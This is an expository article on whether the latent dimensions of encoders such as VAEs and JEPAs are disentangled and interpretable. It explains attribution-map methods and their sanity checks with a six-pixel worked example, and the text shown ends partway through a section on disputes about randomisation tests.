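# Whether the latent dimensions of learned encoders are disentangled and interpretable

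## What a latent dimension is and what is claimed about it

An encoder is the part of a machine-learning model that turns an input into a short list of numbers. For example, it might turn a grey photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 brightness values, into ten numbers. The encoder maps an input x to a vector z = (z₁, …, z_d). Researchers call z the latent vector and each entry z_j a latent dimension, or sometimes a latent unit or latent index. They often claim that each latent dimension stands for one thing a person could name, such as the position of an object or the strength of the light. Usually nobody decides beforehand what a given dimension should stand for. Training adjusts the encoder's weights until the model does well at some task, and people find out afterwards whether the dimension stands for anything.

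This hope rests on a common view of how data are generated. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a process in which a random draw fixes a small number of underlying properties, called factors of variation, which then produce the image. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists pose, content, the location of objects and lighting as factors for natural images.

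These factors are mixed together in an image's pixels. In *Representation Learning*, a review that much of the later work cites, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give the example of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, which jointly determine every brightness value. Shadows can even create the appearance of an edge where no object ends. They proposed that a good representation should disentangle the factors, keeping as much information as is practical and separating it by factor, whereas an invariant representation discards whatever the task at hand does not need. They favored keeping the information because nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will require.

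### The variational autoencoder

Much of the work on disentangling uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that maps a latent vector back to an input. The two networks train together so that what comes out of the decoder resembles what went into the encoder. The VAE adds random noise in the middle and a penalty on the information that passes through. For a single image x, a training step goes like this:

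1. The encoder computes two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j.
2. The program draws a random number ε_j from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and sets z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j.
3. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction, and the reconstruction loss measures how badly it matches x.
4. A second term measures how far the distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j lies from the standard normal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for normal distributions has the closed form KL_j = ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²).
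5. The optimiser changes the weights of both networks so as to lower the total.

The total is

loss = reconstruction loss + β · (KL₁ + … + KL_d),

with β = 1 in the original VAE.

The KL term penalizes the encoder for sending information to the decoder. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent dimension as a noisy channel between the two. If μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every input, then KL_j is zero and the decoder receives only noise through that channel. A dimension in this state, or very near it, is inactive. To send information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or shrink the noise, and both increase the KL term. For example, with μ_j = 2 and σ_j = 0.1, the formula gives about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Training therefore tends to keep a dimension active only where the gain in reconstruction exceeds the added penalty.

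Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced *β-VAE*, which differs from the VAE only in that the researcher sets β, the weight on the KL divergence term, usually above 1. They inspected the model with latent traversals, in which they encoded an image, moved one latent dimension step by step from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decoded each step. On photographs of celebrities, the VAE dimension that turned the head also changed the person's emotion, gender and glasses. With β = 250, the model separated the direction of the head from emotion and hair style.

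That evidence is rows of decoded faces that the reader judges by eye, though Higgins and colleagues also proposed a numerical score. They set β to 250 for celebrity faces, 20 for computer-generated faces and 5 for chairs. No formula gives the right value, so they recommend choosing it with the score, which needs some labelled data, or by looking at the pictures. A high β makes the reconstructions worse because fine detail is lost.

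The difference is easier to see with a much simpler data set. Burgess and colleagues trained both models on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The β-VAE, with β = 150, used two latent dimensions to represent these two factors. The VAE used four, and moving along one of them sometimes made the dot jump.

In a VAE, the sampled z_j changes each time the program runs, which makes it awkward to study. Locatello and colleagues note that researchers usually take the mean μ_j as the representation and ignore the noise. The value of a latent dimension is then a deterministic function of the pixels.

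### Encoders that train without a decoder

Many current encoders are trained without reconstructing their input. Contrastive methods make two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and train the encoder to give the copies similar latent vectors and different images dissimilar ones. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained to predict latent vectors. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes the version for sequences such as video, in which the encoder maps the current observation to a latent vector and a second network, the predictor, forecasts the latent vector of the next observation. The loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the encoder's actual output for that next observation.

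With this loss alone, an encoder can make the forecast trivially correct by outputting the same useless vector for every input. This failure is called collapse. One remedy is to add a loss term that pushes the latent vectors towards a chosen distribution. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses an isotropic Gaussian, meaning independent normal variables of equal variance. Another remedy, which *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes as typical, is to treat two encoders differently. One processes the visible part of the input, the other produces the target from the hidden part, and the training gradients do not directly update the target encoder.

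Without a decoder, it is harder to find out what a dimension means. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that a JEPA produces no reconstructed output through which to inspect the encoder, so one cannot vary a dimension and see how the output changes. Maes and colleagues got round this by training a separate decoder on the latent vectors, solely to inspect them. Such a decoder recovered the general scene, but their decoded predictions lost finer details such as the angle of a robot's gripper.

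It is also less clear what such an encoder retains. A VAE has to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the image, whereas a JEPA can drop properties that do not help prediction. Levy and colleagues show that which properties it keeps depends on how they relate to one another. For example, the colour of a traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, which is a reason to drop it, but it helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, which is a reason to keep it.

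### Dimensions and directions

A latent direction is a weighted combination of latent dimensions, w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d. A single dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Much of the confusion about interpretability comes from mistaking results about directions for results about dimensions.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a known factor from the whole latent vector, so it finds a direction in the latent space. Maes and colleagues trained probes on the 192-number latent vectors of their JEPA in a simulated task where an agent pushes a block across a table. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.974 for the agent's location, 0.986 for the block's location and 0.902 for the block's angle. These high correlations show that the vector holds the information in a form that a linear model can use. They don't show whether any single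 dimension tracks the block's angle, because the probe could use all 192.

Researchers have used the word "disentangled" in two senses. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls factors disentangled when a linear transformation of the representation recovers them, ideally using only a few of the representation's elements. Higgins and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a single latent unit responds to a single factor and is relatively insensitive to the others. Claims about individual latent dimensions require the stricter sense, in which each dimension depends on at most one factor. A dimension that depends on several is called mixed, or entangled.

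A reason not to expect the stricter sense to hold by default is that a JEPA's prediction loss does not favor individual latent dimensions over mixtures of them. *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes that once the prediction error reaches zero, any invertible linear remixing of the latent dimensions also has zero error, provided the predictor changes to match.

### Four claims that run together

When somebody calls a latent dimension interpretable, they may be asserting any of four things.

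The weakest claim is that the latent vector contains the factor. Levy and colleagues say that a latent vector represents a feature when the feature's value can be recovered from it, which is what probes test. The result can depend on the probe. When Maes and colleagues replaced a linear probe with a small neural network, the correlation for the block's angle rose from 0.902 to 0.990, so no single direction captured all the information. The result also depends on capacity, meaning how much information the latent vector can carry. In a simplified model that Burgess and colleagues trained on drawings of small shapes, a capacity of 3.1 nats reproduced only a shape's position, and its rotation did not appear in the reconstructions until around 23.8 nats.

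A stronger claim is that one dimension responds to the factor and to nothing else. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters in practice. If each dimension mixes an object's position with the scene's brightness, predictions are no worse, but a controller that can adjust only one dimension will change the lighting whenever it moves the object. *SplitJEPA* (2026) likewise found, in simulations where every method used the same encoder, that equally informative representations can organise the factors very differently.

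Latent dimensions can mix factors even when the latent space is arranged in an orderly and meaningful way. Lyo, Simoncelli and Savin (2025), in *Disentangled Representations via Score-Based Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE whose decoder is a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise in stages) on pictures of a disk. The disk's horizontal and vertical position formed an approximately rectangular grid in the latent space. When they varied the background brightness along with the horizontal position, the layout was approximately polar, like the rings and spokes of a dartboard. A point's left-right coordinate on a dartboard depends on both its ring and its spoke, so a single latent dimension in this layout mixes brightness and position.

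An attribution map for a latent dimension scores each input pixel by how much it matters to that dimension's value. The next claim is that the high scores are concentrated in one region, such as a single object. People readily take a compact map as a sign that the dimension represents the object there, and a map with high scores spread over most of the image as a sign that it represents nothing in particular.

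The last claim is that a person can name the dimension. This depends partly on the person, including what they look at, which words they have, and how strict they are. Higgins and colleagues labelled one of the dimensions they found in the celebrity photographs as skin colour and another as image saturation. They described a third as a transition from an elderly man to a younger woman. That description fits what the traversal shows well enough to be usable, but by ordinary standards it covers two properties.

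Papers often make several of these claims at once. One sentence in the abstract of *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) mentions both separating factors into variables with semantic meaning and the explainable representations that result. Lyo and colleagues report "factorized, semantic latent dimensions" and, a few lines later, interpretability. Burgess and colleagues more cautiously call a disentangled representation "often interpretable".

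None of the four claims implies the next. A vector can contain a factor that no single dimension encodes alone. A dimension can encode one factor alone and still have a map that covers the whole image. People may be unable to name what a dimension encodes even when its map is compact.

### A six-pixel example

Real encoders have too many weights for anyone to check these gaps by hand, so a toy case is useful. Take an image of six pixels in a row. Two objects lie on it, one covering the first pair of pixels and the other covering the last pair, with bare background between them. The brightness of the first object is a, that of the second is b, and the illumination g adds to everything:

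- pixels 1 and 2 have the value a + g
- pixels 3 and 4 have the value g
- pixels 5 and 6 have the value b + g

The three factors a, b and g are independent standard normal variables. They can be negative, so they are best read as departures from an average brightness. A factor's footprint is the set of pixels that change when the factor changes, an idea that Zheng and colleagues use in a more general form. The footprint of a is the first pair of pixels, the footprint of b is the last pair, and the footprint of g is all six.

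Encoder A outputs a, b and g. It can do so by averaging each pair, reading g from the middle pair and subtracting it from the other two averages. Encoder B does the same and then replaces a and b with two combinations:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Its third output is again g. Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, and the first object then brightens by one unit.

| | Before | After a rises by 1 |
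|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Encoder A (a, b, g) | 2, 1, 0.5 | 3, 1, 0.5 |
| Encoder B (u, v, g) | 2.12, 0.71, 0.5 | 2.83, 1.41, 0.5 |

One output changes in encoder A, and two change in encoder B. A traversal also shows that u and v each mix the brightness of the two objects. Raising u while v stays fixed brightens both objects, and raising v brightens the first while dimming the second. By contrast, g has its own dimension in both encoders.

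Encoder B still retains all the information. Since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, a linear probe on its outputs recovers both brightnesses exactly, and a decoder for either encoder could redraw all six pixels without error. In encoder B, a and b are directions that don't line up with any single dimension.

The two encoders' outputs have the same distribution, because u and v are also independent standard normal variables, so we cannot tell from the data alone which encoder has found the true factors. Zheng and colleagues use the same rotation, (z_i ± z_j)/√2, to show how two latent variables can mix without changing the latent vector's statistics.

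## How an attribution map for one latent dimension is computed

An attribution method explains a single number. In image classification, that number is the network's score for a class such as "cat". For a latent dimension, it is z_j. The method treats the encoder as a function z_j(x) from the pixels to that number and gives each pixel x_i a score M_i. An encoder with ten latent dimensions therefore has ten maps for every image.

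In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to t-SNE, a technique that arranges data points on a flat plot. t-SNE produces coordinates for the points but no function that computes them from an input, so the researchers train a neural encoder to reproduce the coordinates. They then compute a separate attribution map for each coordinate.

The methods differ in which changes to the image they consider. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method assumes something, such as a reference image or a way of removing pixels. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

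### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the gradient,

M_i = ∂z_j/∂x_i,

which is the rate at which z_j changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter and the other pixels stay the same. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, computes this rate for every pixel in one backward pass through the encoder. Maps for ten latent dimensions cost one forward pass and ten backward passes.

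In the six-pixel example, encoder A computes the brightness of the first object as a = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₃ + x₄)/2. The gradient map of a is (½, ½, −½, −½, 0, 0) for every image because the encoder is linear. A deep encoder generally has a different gradient at each image, and that gradient describes only how the latent dimension responds to very small changes to the image.

A gradient-based map can miss pixels that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a latent dimension that has levelled off can have a nearly blank map for an image that shows its factor strongly.

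Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. One explanation, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, is that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people can't tell apart. SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out by adding random noise to the image n times and taking the mean of the gradients:

M_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂z_j/∂x_i at x + ε_k, with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²I).

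*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as a σ of 10–20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest pixels. The method takes n times as much computation as a plain gradient. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the result also describes the encoder less precisely at the image itself. Averaging doesn't help much with a dimension that has levelled off, unless the noise is large enough to reach inputs where the function still slopes. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), also applies the averaging to other kinds of map, including integrated gradients.

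### Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with level stretches by comparing the image x with a second image x′, the baseline. The formula is

M_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂z_j/∂x_i at x′ + t(x − x′) dt.

In practice, a program changes the baseline into the image in small steps, computes each pixel's gradient at every step, and multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. For their level function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

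The scores always account for the whole change in this way:

M₁ + M₂ + … = z_j(x) − z_j(x′).

This property, which a plain gradient lacks, is called completeness. It means that each score is a share of a known total, in the units of z_j.

A baseline is harder to choose for a latent dimension than for a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is near zero, and for object recognition a black image works because it shows no object. But z_j need not be close to zero for a black image. If the dimension encodes brightness, a black image may well give it one of its most extreme values, and the attributions would then be relative to that extreme.

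The choice can change which pixels appear in the map at all. Take the image from the six-pixel example with pixels 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, for which a = 2:

| Baseline | Scores for a | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| all pixels 0 | 1.25, 1.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0, 0 | 2 |
| all pixels 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

Both maps are correct and complete. The middle pair disappears with the second baseline because those pixels have the same value in the image and the baseline, although the encoder still subtracts the pair. The review by Wang and colleagues describes the same effect in photographs, where a black baseline gives a black object no score.

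The path from baseline to image is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path, and notes that completeness holds for every path. The straight line also guarantees symmetry, which means that two pixels that play the same role and have the same values always get the same score. However, the half-faded images along this line may look like nothing in the training data, so part of the score can come from the encoder's behaviour on images it never receives in use.

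Gradient SHAP avoids relying on one baseline. It draws baselines at random, often from the data set, and picks a random point on the line from each one to the image:

M_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂z_j/∂x_i at x′ + U(x − x′) + ε,

where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and ε is a little noise, as in SmoothGrad. Without the noise, the method is known as expected gradients. The scores then add up, on average, to z_j(x) minus the mean of z_j over the baselines. This suits a VAE, because the KL term pulls the latent values towards a distribution with mean zero, so the total should be close to z_j itself. Each draw costs one gradient. With few draws, two runs on the same image give visibly different maps.

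The name refers to Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players by averaging each player's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule can disagree even when both are complete. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each. The researchers consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

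### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. A program covers one region R of the image with a neutral value, runs the encoder again and records the difference:

M_R = z_j(x) − z_j(x with R covered).

One forward pass computes every latent dimension, so maps for ten dimensions need no more passes than a map for one. The number of passes depends on the number of regions. A 64 by 64 image needs 64 passes with non-overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and 4,096 if each pixel is its own region. Larger patches need fewer passes but give a coarser map.

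Covering part of an image can produce an image unlike any in the training set, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may change for that reason alone. Occlusion can also miss information that appears twice. If a dimension equals the maximum brightness of two pixels, and both are equally bright, covering either one leaves the dimension unchanged, so both get a score of zero.

### Grad-CAM for the latent dimensions of a VAE

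Grad-CAM works on the activations of a late convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into a stack of coarser images called channels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, adapted it to latent dimensions in the following steps:

1. The encoder processes the image, and the program draws a latent vector z and stores the channels A₁, …, A_n of the last convolutional layer.
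2. For one dimension z_j, backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to every position (p, q) in every channel.
3. The program averages the gradients over the T positions in each channel to get one weight, α_k = (1/T) · Σ ∂z_j/∂A_k(p, q).
4. The map is M = ReLU(α₁A₁ + … + α_nA_n), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The program then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The method needs little computation because the backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer.

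The map has the resolution of the chosen layer. To detect anomalies such as cars and bicycles in 100 by 100 pixel video frames of a pedestrian walkway, Liu and colleagues tried layers of 50 by 50, 25 by 25 and 12 by 12. They backpropagated from the sum of all the latent means and scored the maps by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. The three layers scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.91 respectively, compared with 0.86 for the difference between the frame and its reconstruction. The choice of layer made little difference for detecting anomalies, but a 12 by 12 grid can't show which edge of a small shape a dimension depends on.

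Two of the steps fit latent dimensions poorly. One is the ReLU, which makes sense for a class score because people want to see the evidence for the class. A latent dimension has no preferred sign. If the encoder output −z_j and the decoder flipped it back, the VAE would work just as well, but the map would show the regions that the ReLU had removed.

The averaging in step 3 can also produce a blank map for a dimension that encodes position. Suppose z_j adds up the activations on the right of a channel and subtracts those on the left, so that it tracks where an object is. The positive and negative gradients then average to zero, so the weight is zero and the map is blank.

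### Choosing what to explain

All of these methods can explain any number that the encoder's output determines, so z_j is only one option. In a VAE there is a choice even for a single dimension, because the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Liu and colleagues explain a random sample, z_j = μ_j + σ_jε_j. Its gradient is

∂z_j/∂x_i = ∂μ_j/∂x_i + ε_j · ∂σ_j/∂x_i,

so the map mixes in whatever makes the encoder more or less certain, with a random weight that changes from run to run. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, compute Gradient SHAP maps from the mean instead. So do Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, with expected gradients and occlusion. The mean is the better target for claims about a representation, since it is what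 researchers normally use as the representation.

Some maps explain a block of dimensions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) splits the latent means into a relevant and an irrelevant part, trains a classifier on each and applies Grad-CAM to the classifier's score for the true class. The resulting map depends on the classifier as well as the encoder, and it doesn't show what each dimension in a block contributes.

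A latent direction is another possible target. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, start from labelled images, for example of people who smile and people who don't. They average the latent vectors of each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a concept vector c. The number they explain is the dot product of c with the image's latent vector:

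S = c₁z₁ + … + c_dz_d, so that ∂S/∂x_i = c₁ · ∂z₁/∂x_i + … + c_d · ∂z_d/∂x_i.

With plain gradients, the attribution map for a direction in latent space is a weighted sum of the maps for the individual dimensions, so scores with opposite signs can cancel.

Brocki and Chung trained a VAE with 400 latent dimensions on photographs of celebrities and computed the maps with two modified forms of the gradient. The maps highlighted hats and eyebrows but not glasses. To find out why, they pasted squares into some of the photographs. The concept score separated photographs with a square from those without for both black and blue squares, but the map highlighted only the blue square. The latent direction had captured the black square and the gradient calculation had missed it, so a blank area in such a map is weak evidence that the encoder does not use that part of the image.

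Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted a map for encoders whose individual dimensions have no known meaning. Instead of picking one dimension, they explain the inner product

g_x(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = z₁(x)·z₁(x̃) + … + z_d(x)·z_d(x̃),

where f is the encoder, x is the image in question and stays fixed, and x̃ is the copy whose pixels the method varies. Each dimension counts in proportion to its value for x. With a complete method, the scores add up to the squared length of the latent vector, ‖f(x)‖², minus a baseline term. The map costs as much as a map for one dimension.

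For the six-pixel image above, encoder A outputs (2, 1, 0.5), so g_x = 2a + b + 0.5g. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the scores 2.5, 2.5, −0.625, −0.625, 0.75 and 0.75. They sum to 5.25, which is 2² + 1² + 0.5².

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the latent space leaves the whole-vector map unchanged, because a rotation preserves inner products. This is an advantage when the axes are arbitrary, but it also means that encoders A and B have identical whole-vector maps, even though B mixes the two objects in its first two outputs. A whole-vector map therefore cannot show whether single dimensions are disentangled. Jung and colleagues instead combine their maps by adding up the absolute scores over the coordinates, and that sum does change under rotation.

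Several similar methods also compute their target from the whole latent vector. *RELAX* (2021) covers the image with many random masks and measures how similar each masked copy's latent vector is to the original. A pixel matters if the similarity tends to drop when a mask hides it. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to liver CT scans and notes that reliable scores depend on the number of masks. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) contrasts the image's similarity to a chosen set of other images with its similarity to a second set.

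*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) computes attributions for the squared length of the vector directly. The plain gradient of this target is twice that of Crabbé and van der Schaar's target, but the paper uses a Grad-CAM-style map instead. The maps were more spread out for a photograph of a cat with a laptop behind it than for a version cropped to the cat. Because the target combines several dimensions into one number, such a map can't show whether one dimension responds to both objects or different dimensions respond to one each.

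Each map described so far covers a single image, but a claim about a latent dimension is usually meant to hold for the whole data set. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) computes one map per output over a collection of game screens. The method looks for patterns of pixels that both vary a lot across the screens and strongly affect the output. A pixel that never changes in the data gets zero attribution, even if its gradient is large.

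### What the encoder reads and what the dimension changes

The maps described so far show which pixels the encoder uses to compute a latent dimension. The decoder's derivative, ∂x_i/∂z_j, measures the reverse, which is how each pixel changes when the dimension changes. A latent traversal shows the same effect in larger steps and requires one decoder pass per step. If the dimension encodes exactly one factor and the decoder is accurate, the pixels that change are the ones that factor affects.

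It is natural to expect the two to match. Encoder A shows that they need not, even when every dimension is perfectly disentangled:

| Dimension | What the encoder reads (∂z_j/∂x) | What the dimension changes (∂x/∂z_j) |
|---|---|---|
| a (first object) | ½, ½, −½, −½, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| b (second object) | 0, 0, −½, −½, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| g (illumination) | 0, 0, ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

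Illumination changes every pixel, but the encoder computes it from only two. It uses four pixels to compute the brightness of the first object, which changes only two pixels. Someone who saw only the map for g might conclude that the dimension describes something in the middle of the image, where there is only background.

The middle pixels appear in the map for a because the encoder has to cancel the illumination. More generally, if encoding a decoded image returns the original latent vector, then

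Σ_i (∂z_j/∂x_i)(∂x_i/∂z_k) = 1 if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

So if we multiply the map for a by the footprint of g pixel by pixel, the products must add up to zero. The first two pixels contribute ½ each, so two others must contribute −½ each.

Pixels 3 and 4 are always equal in this data set, so an encoder that read the illumination from pixel 3 alone would match this encoder's output on every image. Its map for g would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The footprints would not change, because they depend only on how the data are generated. An encoder map thus partly reflects which of several equivalent sources of information the encoder learned to use.

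In practice, traversals and encoder maps work best together. Klein and colleagues first use traversals to work out what a dimension does, then check the encoder map against that reading. On handwritten digits, a traversal of one dimension made the strokes thicker, and the map for an "eight" had positive scores on the strokes and negative scores on the empty area around them. Another dimension tilted the digit, and its map formed an X, positive along the line leaning right and negative along the other. The traversals were needed to name these properties because a map shows which parts of the image affect the dimension, but not whether thickness or tilt causes the effect. A match between the map and the traversal is good supporting evidence, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence against a dimension, as the illumination in encoder A shows.

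Traversals also have limits, because they require a decoder, and a blurry decoder hides fine details that the dimension encodes. Klein and colleagues suggest encoder maps, which bypass the decoder, as a partial remedy. Similarly, Jung and colleagues explain the encoder's output rather than the reconstruction, because the reconstruction depends both on what the latent vector retains and on how well the decoder can restore it.

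Encoders that feed a diffusion model provide a third kind of map. In *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024) turn each latent dimension into a vector called a concept token. While the diffusion model generates an image, each position in its internal feature grid receives information from all the tokens, with more weight on those that match it better. This step is called cross-attention, and the weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q comes from the positions and K from the tokens. The weights for one token, laid out over the grid, form its map. On computer-generated scenes of a shape in a room, Yang and colleagues found tokens whose maps highlighted the wall or the floor.

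These maps resemble attribution maps, but they show where the generator attends to a token, not which pixels the encoder used or how much the image would change if the dimension changed. The weights at each position also sum to 1 across the tokens, so every position must put weight on some token, even if none of them matters there. Jun, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, add that the diffusion model also receives a noisy version of the image, and may rely on that and ignore the latent dimensions, especially early in training. A VAE decoder receives only the latent dimensions. Finding out what a dimension changes in a diffusion model still requires changing it and generating the image again.

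### How the scores become a picture

Researchers then display the scores as colours, and this step can change the impression a map gives as much as the choice of method can. One decision is whether to show the sign of each score. Klein and colleagues show positive and negative scores in red and blue in some figures, and absolute values in purple in others. For colour photographs, the original gradient method takes the largest absolute value among the red, green and blue channels, which also discards the sign.

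With signs kept, the map for a in encoder A shows the object in one colour and the adjacent background in the other, which suggests a comparison between the two. With absolute values, the map becomes (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0), a uniform block over two thirds of the image, so the object no longer stands out. If only positive scores are kept, as in Grad-CAM, the map covers the object exactly and does not show the subtraction.

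Smoothing removes speckle, but it can also weaken real structure. If each pixel in the signed map for a is averaged with its two neighbours, the scores on either side of the object's edge shrink from ½ and −½ to about 0.17 and −0.17, so the step across the edge falls from 1 to about 0.33. Taking absolute values before smoothing prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but produces a broader patch. Enlarging a coarse Grad-CAM map also smooths it, giving it soft outlines that can look more precise than the original grid.

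The last decision is the colour scale. If each panel has its own scale, the largest score in each panel always gets the strongest colour. An inactive dimension whose scores never exceed 0.005 then looks as vivid as one whose scores reach 0.5, and its random leftover scores look like a real diffuse map. Crabbé and van der Schaar use one scale for all the dimensions of an image, which leaves inactive dimensions blank but can make weak, real patterns too faint to see.

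A shared scale is fair only if the dimensions have comparable units. An encoder trained without a KL term or a similar constraint could output one dimension at ten times its usual size, which would multiply every score in that dimension's gradient map by ten without changing what the dimension represents. Dividing each map by its dimension's standard deviation over the data set corrects for this, but in inactive dimensions it would amplify the noise again. Printing the largest score and the standard deviation beside each panel lets readers tell which maps show amplified noise.

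## What tests of these maps have found

An attribution method produces a map for any network, even one that has learned nothing, so a plausible map alone is not evidence. Most tests of these methods use image classifiers, and only a few use encoders.

### Whether a map depends on training

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and computed the map again. If the map hardly changes, no one can use it to find out what the network learned. They randomised the weights both in a cascade from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of the properly trained network.

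They ran the cascade on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no learning.

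The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the pixel scores. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

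The outline survives randomisation because integrated gradients multiplies by the image minus the baseline, which contains the picture. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out this multiplication, and the similarity between maps made before and after randomisation fell by almost half. They point out that Gradient SHAP uses the same multiplier, and recommend comparing maps with and without it.

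The six-pixel image with values 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 shows the effect. Let encoder A stand for a trained encoder, and compare its map for a with the map of an untrained encoder whose single output has random weights:

| Method | Encoder A, map for a | Untrained encoder | Correlation | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ½, ½, −½, −½, 0, 0 | 0.3, −0.4, −0.5, 0.2, −0.4, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 |
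| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.25, 1.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0, 0 | 0.75, −1, −0.25, 0.1, −0.6, 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.72 |

With integrated gradients and absolute values, the maps for both encoders peak on the first object only because it is the brightest part of the image, even though the two encoders have nothing in common.

Plain gradients can also reflect the image because of the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter outputs around it are positive. In a uniform region, the pattern of positive outputs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even though the filter is random.

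### Disputes about the randomisation test

Later researchers accepted that a useful map must depend on the model, but disagreed about what the test measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map is most likely to highlight it too. Similar maps from the two networks are then weak evidence about the method.

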